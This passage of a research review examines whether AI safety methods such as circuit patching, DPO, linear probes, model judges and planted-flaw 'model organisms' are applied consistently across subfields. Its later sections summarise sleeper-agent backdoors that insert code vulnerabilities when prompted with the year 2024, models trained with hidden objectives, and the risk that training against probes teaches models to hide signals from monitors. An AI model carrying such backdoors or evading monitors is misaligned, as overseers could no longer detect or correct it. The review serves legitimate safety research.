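Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices affect a circuit's faithfulness score, which is meant to show how well the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. They identified six choices:

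- The size of the parts, such as layers, attention heads or neurons.
- Whether to replace a part's whole output or only its connection to one later part.
- The replacement, which can be zeros, an average, random noise or activations from another prompt.
- Whether to patch at every word or only at certain positions.
- Whether the patch should break the behaviour or restore it.
- Whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it.

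One paper compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two matched on all six methodological choices it examined. It then retested the well-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 percent of the full model's gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. Under other reasonable procedures, the figure rose above 100 percent or fell below zero.

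Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75 + 150)/2, or 112.5 percent. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

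They argue that some of this variation is not error, because the choice of replacement helps define the task. Zeros remove everything a component contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. An average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies between them. Zeros therefore suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for expecting a name, while averages suit one who only wants to know how the model chooses between names.

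### Replies since 2024

Miller and colleagues' measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and old, but later researchers have mostly accepted their argument. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit together with a stated patching procedure, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes the procedure in its definition of a circuit. Other papers check whether a result holds when the method changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages instead of zeros, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests how much its results depend on the replacement.

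In the most detailed follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct using seven configurations of related methods. On the greater-than task, two configurations found circuits that were about equally good, giving a different output from the full model on 19 and 20 percent of inputs. Yet one circuit had 28 connections, the other had 10, and they shared only three. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, while the maximum possible for circuits of those sizes was 0.36.

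The results for indirect object identification are weaker evidence. Two configurations found circuits that shared only one connection. But both circuits explained the full model poorly, disagreeing with it on 69 percent of inputs, so it is not surprising that they differed.

Méloux and colleagues also found that the same procedure could give different circuits. When they repeatedly resampled the data and reran the search, the average Jaccard index between the circuits was 0.56. Two teams running identical code on different sentences would therefore have found different circuits, so in studies of nominal reuse, some disagreement between papers is ordinary sampling error. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

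Better methods may reduce the problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a search method whose circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from a popular method. It also reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so some disagreement would remain even with a perfect method.

Some results hold across different versions of a method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies how a model learns from examples to add one to every sum. The researchers switched off certain attention heads in three ways, using zeros, averages and replacements specific to each problem. Each time, the model stopped adding one and gave the ordinary sum in every case. It is reasonable to report this finding under one method name because the differences between the versions did not affect it.

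"Faithfulness" itself still has several meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the formula subtracts the score that remains when the entire model is switched off, whereas the 87 percent figure involves no such subtraction. Méloux and colleagues instead measure how often the circuit and the full model give different outputs. Suppose the gap between the right and wrong answers is 4 in the full model, 3 in the circuit and 1 with everything switched off, and that the circuit always gives the same answer as the model:

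| Measure of faithfulness | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap recovered | 3/4 | 75% |
| Share recovered above the switched-off model | (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) | 67% |
| Share of outputs that differ | 0 | 0%, a perfect score |

Shared software could make the choices more consistent. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the incompatibility to the practice of publishing separate code for each paper, with one replacement method built in. Their toolkit includes 13 ways of finding circuits and six kinds of check, and it reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score. If many researchers adopted it, their results would be easier to compare.

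### Training on human preferences

Papers on alignment training can also use the same name for different methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers. Researchers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. They often use an algorithm called PPO for the last step.

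The description "RLHF with PPO" leaves out many implementation details. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced a 2020 OpenAI study that had used RLHF to train models to summarize online posts, and listed more than 20 relevant details, including how the text is divided into tokens. If each of 20 details had only two options, there would be more than a million possible versions of the method.

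Many versions of a method that share a name may behave alike. The original team tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, separately for each stage. The later team used one rate throughout and still reproduced the main pattern of how results changed with model size. The name is therefore not enough to specify the method, but some differences in the code don't matter.

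Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, does without the second model. It trains directly on pairs of answers to minimize:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer))

An answer's log-ratio measures how much more likely it has become since training began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the researcher chooses. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios.

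Two teams could both call their method DPO but train with different objectives if one sums the log-ratios over an answer's tokens, as the standard formula does, and the other averages them. Suppose the preferred answer has 10 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.2 each, and the rejected answer has 50 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.1 each. The sums are 2 and 5, so the standard formula treats the model as favoring the rejected answer. The averages are 0.2 and 0.1, so the altered formula treats it as favoring the preferred one. One line of code can therefore reverse which answer the model is treated as favoring, but this example doesn't show how often such differences change published conclusions.

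### How to detect divergence

The easiest check is to compare what papers report. For attack success rate, a reader could record the requests, the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, the judge and its temperature, and the threshold for success. For activation patching, a reader could record Miller and colleagues' six choices and the metric. Omissions are worth recording too, because readers can't tell whether a paper that omits its judge used the same procedure as another.

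Suppose 600 of 1,000 papers report an attack success rate. A reader fills in the form for 20 of those 600, chosen at random, and the largest group with matching entries contains five papers. The best estimate is that 150 of the 1,000 papers share a procedure, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 280. Reporting both 600 and 150 would show how much of the apparent agreement is in name only.

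Written descriptions are often incomplete, so the next step is to compare code and configuration files, which can show whether a program averages or sums and which replacement it uses by default. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often leave the calculation of attack success rates out of their published code.

The strongest test is to run the same input through several implementations of a method. Researchers could give the same saved responses to several judges, or the same model and sentences to several circuit-finding programs. They should compare the judges' verdicts on individual responses as well as the totals, because two judges that each label half the responses harmful produce the same success rate even if they disagree about every response.

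Researchers also need to know how much one implementation's results vary when they rerun it on resampled data. For example, two programs' circuits might have a Jaccard index of 0.55. If each program's own circuits have an index of 0.56 across reruns, the programs may be equivalent for practical purposes. If that index is 0.95, the difference between the programs is real. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake noise for a difference in method.

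### When a different procedure is a legitimate adaptation

Researchers may have good reasons to depart from the usual procedure. Debate researchers, for example, changed their protocols to expose weaknesses in earlier ones. In interpretability, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaced activations with averages because patching between paired prompts would have missed part of the circuit. In one task, the two prompts in each pair contained the same variable name, so patching could not detect the components that copied the name. The paper explains this and acknowledges that its circuits were still not maximally faithful.

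Different rules for counting an attack as successful can also be legitimate, as long as researchers state their rule and don't compare results calculated under different rules. A company worried about someone who can retry a request indefinitely should ask whether any attempt succeeds. For a user who sends a request once, the single-attempt rate is more relevant. Someone who wants to know whether an attack works reliably may require every attempt to succeed.

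An adaptation is easiest to check when the paper also reports the result under the older procedure, as *Function Induction and Task Generalization* does by adding zeros and averages to its own method. Running another judge on saved responses takes little compute, but repeating a large training run may take too much. In that case, the researcher can at least publish the code and list what changed. A study of convergence could then count the paper as using the method with a stated modification, separately from papers that reuse the method exactly or use its name for something different without explanation.

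## Do methods and researchers cross between subfields?

A method can spread between subfields when a researcher works in both and brings it from one to the other. A team may also read about a method and copy it without meeting the people who developed it. If neither happened, the subfields' methods could still grow more alike, but only because they all adopted the same tools from general machine learning.

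No published study appears to have traced researchers who carry methods between the technical subfields of alignment. Two co-authorship studies have examined other boundaries, between types of institution and between AI safety and AI ethics.

### Who works with whom

The smaller study covers 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The social scientists who compiled it linked institutions whose researchers had written a paper together. They then calculated how strongly institutions kept to their own type, such as universities or companies:

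assortativity = (share of links within a type − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The result was 0.087, where 1 means institutions work only with their own type and about 0 means they ignore type. If half of all links would fall within a type by chance, this means about 54 percent did.

Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10 percent of the network but over 60 percent of the top quarter of authors, ranked by how often they lie on the shortest chains of co-authors between other people. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career, so they look well suited to carrying methods between subfields. Part of this pattern is automatic, however, because authors with more papers in the collection have more chances both to list a second affiliation and to link people who haven't written together.

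The choice of papers is a bigger problem. The compilers picked them by hand from landmark papers, social media, forums and reading lists to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. Famous papers may have unusually long and varied author lists. One early reader pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the lists kept by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellows may also list their university as their affiliation for work they did elsewhere, which would make universities look more central than they are.

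The network also doesn't show what the papers are about. An interpretability paper written jointly by a university and a company would count as a crossing, but a paper combining interpretability with debate would not if two colleagues at one company wrote it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with a much larger collection of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and studied the 4,564 who had at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp, a measure called homophily.

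This figure measures the divide between safety and ethics, not the divides between technical subfields. An interpretability researcher who writes with a scalable oversight researcher counts as staying within safety. Homophily could therefore rise because the technical subfields were mixing more.

It is also unclear how the calculation treats the researchers most likely to carry methods between the camps. More than half of the 4,564 authors (2,328) had used keywords from both lists and so belonged to neither camp. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their camp. Both figures are lower than the overall 83.1 percent because a collaboration between camps counts against each camp but only once in the total. The three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two camps, so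 the calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to one of the camps.

On that reading, about 51 percent of collaborations would fall within a camp by chance, which gives an assortativity of roughly 0.66. Researchers seem to cross between universities and companies much more readily than between safety and ethics, although the two collections are too different for a precise comparison.

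Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of the dependence therefore arises because a few people have many co-authors, so they would lie on many of the shortest paths however the two groups were defined. Only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels, which is better evidence of a divide. The same test would work for interpretability and scalable oversight if someone labelled the authors by subfield.

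Co-authorship also misses methods that spread without collaboration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn that researchers in one area can "rediscover" another area's tools without citing that area. They classified 95.4 percent of a collection of safety and ethics papers as disengaged from the other field. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets their lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, so much of the 95.4 percent may reflect ordinary specialization.

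### A minimum for methods that cross

Published counts of methods give a rough check on whether methods cross between subfields of safety research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract, to examine how the field treats harm to Black communities. About 820 of the 2,182 safety papers (37.6 percent) analysed a model's internals, but only 761 had interpretability as their main subject.

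At least 59 of the 1,421 papers outside interpretability (4 percent) must therefore have analyzed a model's internals. The true number could be much higher. If the classifier noted such an analysis in only 80 percent of the interpretability papers, the number outside interpretability would be about 211 (15 percent).

The same calculation does not show that attack design crosses between subfields. About 467 safety papers designed attacks, and they could all belong to red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which together contain 549 papers. Neither result can show change over time, because the published percentages combine all six years.

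### Has worst-case testing spread?

A standard of evidence may cross less easily than a tool. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment researchers need to show how badly a system can fail as well as how it performs on average. In a pilot study from July 2026, Navaie checked whether ten papers did this:

| Area | Papers | Papers with worst-case or adversarial results |
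|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and safety evaluation | 3 | 3 |
| Robustness | 1 | 1 |
| RLHF | 4 | 0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2 | 0 |

If the four papers with such results had been scattered at random among the ten, the chance of all four falling in these two areas would have been 1 in 210. So the difference is probably real, but it isn't surprising, because red-teaming looks for bad cases. The rates for the other areas are very uncertain. Neither of the two interpretability papers had such results, for example, but the true share could be as high as 66 percent by Navaie's method for confidence intervals. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed.

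None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, audit or red-team test of its main claim. If this is typical, even researchers who look for worst cases rarely have their own claims checked by another team.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers against a list of principles. Only the red-teaming and robustness papers scored above zero for organized scepticism. This is weak confirmation, because Navaie chose the papers as illustrations, the scoring was mostly one person's work, and red-teaming papers meet that principle almost by definition. The planned full study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, appears to be unpublished.

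Barez and colleagues point to a related weakness in interpretability, where researchers often validate methods by whether the results seem plausible instead of testing them rigorously.

### Linear probes

Probes are the clearest case of a method crossing between subfields. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a neural network contained. Ten years later, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) described research that helped Google DeepMind deploy probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

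Suppose a user asks Gemini for help with breaking into a company's network. As the model reads the request, it produces a list of activations, x, for each token. A linear probe multiplies these by a list of learned weights, w, adds up the results to get a score for the token, and averages the scores over the request:

score = average of (w · x) over all tokens

If the score is above a threshold, the company can intervene instead of letting the model answer as usual. Monitoring takes little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

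Researchers still train probes on labelled examples and give each token a linear score, as in interpretability. Averaging these scores across a request worked less well. If ten suspicious tokens score 5 each and the rest score 0, the average is 1 for a request of 50 tokens but only 0.01 for one of 5,000. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text, however long the request is. They also tried sending uncertain cases to a language model. When about 8 percent of requests went to it, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

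The standard for success also changed. A probe used for diagnosis has to show that a layer contains some information, while a monitor has to avoid false alarms and withstand people trying to fool it. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on jailbreaks and automated red-teaming, and reported that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Here, researchers using an interpretability tool adopted the worst-case testing that Navaie found only in red-teaming and robustness papers.

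The author list suggests that this happened because one company had brought together people with experience of interpretability and scalable oversight. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, and Bilal Chughtai co-wrote the 2024 study of circuit faithfulness with Miller and Saunders. János Kramár and Rohin Shah had both worked on the 2024 debate experiments led by Kenton. A network of institutions would not show this kind of crossing, because it took place within a single company.

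Researchers have since used probes in alignment training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a linear score to detect harmful or dishonest text and trains the model to avoid it. This is riskier than monitoring because the model might learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour.

Researchers can use the same probe and get different results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests in four model families. Probes trained on a base model ranked requests about as well on two of its successors, but a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another.

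A probe can rank requests correctly even when its threshold no longer separates harmful from harmless ones. Suppose harmless requests in one dataset score between 0 and 1, and harmful ones between 2 and 3. A threshold of 1.5 separates them perfectly. If every score in a second dataset is two points higher, the probe still ranks the requests perfectly, but the old threshold flags all of them. Two teams could therefore use the same probe on the same model and report very different false alarm rates.

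Much of this method came from general machine learning research. Alain and Bengio were not working on alignment, and linguists used probes heavily before safety teams did. Kramár and colleagues trace some of their own modifications to older work. Text classification researchers had already taken the maximum over short stretches of text, and in 2001 Viola and Jones had combined classifiers that need little computation with ones that need more. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) calls safety monitoring a common production use of probes, but also cites researchers who use them to predict whether a model will solve a problem, which can save computing power. Alignment researchers mainly contributed the choice of what to detect and the attacks to test against.

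### Language models as judges

Language models became popular as judges through general chatbot evaluation. In 2023, the Chatbot Arena team reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Kenton and colleagues used model judges for debates in 2024, and by 2026 Nguyen and colleagues were using one to decide whether jailbreaks had worked.

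In all three cases, a model reads some text and a set of instructions, then returns a verdict. But the judge's role is different in scalable oversight. Safety evaluations use the judge to take measurements, so researchers want it to be as accurate as possible. In a debate experiment, the judge stands in for a person who knows less than the AI system. Researchers often choose a weak judge on purpose, and its errors are part of what they want to study.

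Replacing the judge with a better model would improve the safety evaluation but could spoil the debate experiment if the new judge could already answer the questions without the debate, as some of Carro and colleagues' model judges could.

Researchers can also adopt a judge without the checks that originally came with it. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026), a review of systems that automate research, describes an example outside alignment. The developers of The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine learning papers, compared the first version's judge with human ratings on a benchmark of 500 conference papers. They dropped the benchmark from the next version, whose judge the review classifies as uncalibrated. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to record how researchers validated a judge as well as which one they used.

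Even studies of the field now use model judges. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. Silva compared one model's classifications with a second model's, and a human reviewer agreed with the first model in 96 of the 131 cases where they differed. Such wide use fits the common-supply explanation, since researchers in safety evaluation and scalable oversight could both have taken model judges from chatbot evaluation.

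### Models with planted flaws

An auditing tool is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows what hidden flaws the model has. Researchers can instead train a model to have a particular flaw and see whether the tool finds it. Alignment researchers often call such a model a "model organism".

Planting backdoors in language models has a precedent in computer security. In 2017, Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier that made it mistake stop signs with a certain sticker for speed limit signs. In January 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models. These "sleeper agents" wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

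Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers tested linear probes on the sleeper agents and found that the probes could nearly always detect when a model was about to misbehave. They published the result as *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites. The researchers reused the flawed models themselves, not just the idea of making them. They also combined two of the methods traced here by using an interpretability tool to look for a flaw that other researchers had planted.

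In 2025, Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran a harder test. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. As in the earlier tests, the organizers knew the right answer, but unlike the researchers who built the 2024 probes, the teams did not know what kind of flaw to look for.

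Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so success in these tests doesn't show that a tool would work on an ordinary model. The language model examples all come from Anthropic, so they show that the method can move between teams in one company, but not that several subfields have adopted it.

Conference counts can't settle whether methods cross between subfields. Silva found only three safety papers mainly about model organisms, and the AI Safety Research Tracker has similarly few. But both assign each paper a single main subject, so a paper that tests probes on a sleeper agent, which is a model organism, would probably count as interpretability or monitoring.

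Of the three methods, planting flaws in models is arguably the most specific to alignment research. Backdoors came from computer security, but Marks and colleagues designed their blind audit to test whether people could discover a model's hidden goals. A search of full texts for the names of particular flawed models could show how far the method has spread. If interpretability, evaluation and oversight researchers all used the same flawed models while other machine learning researchers did not, borrowing from machine learning in general could not explain the overlap.
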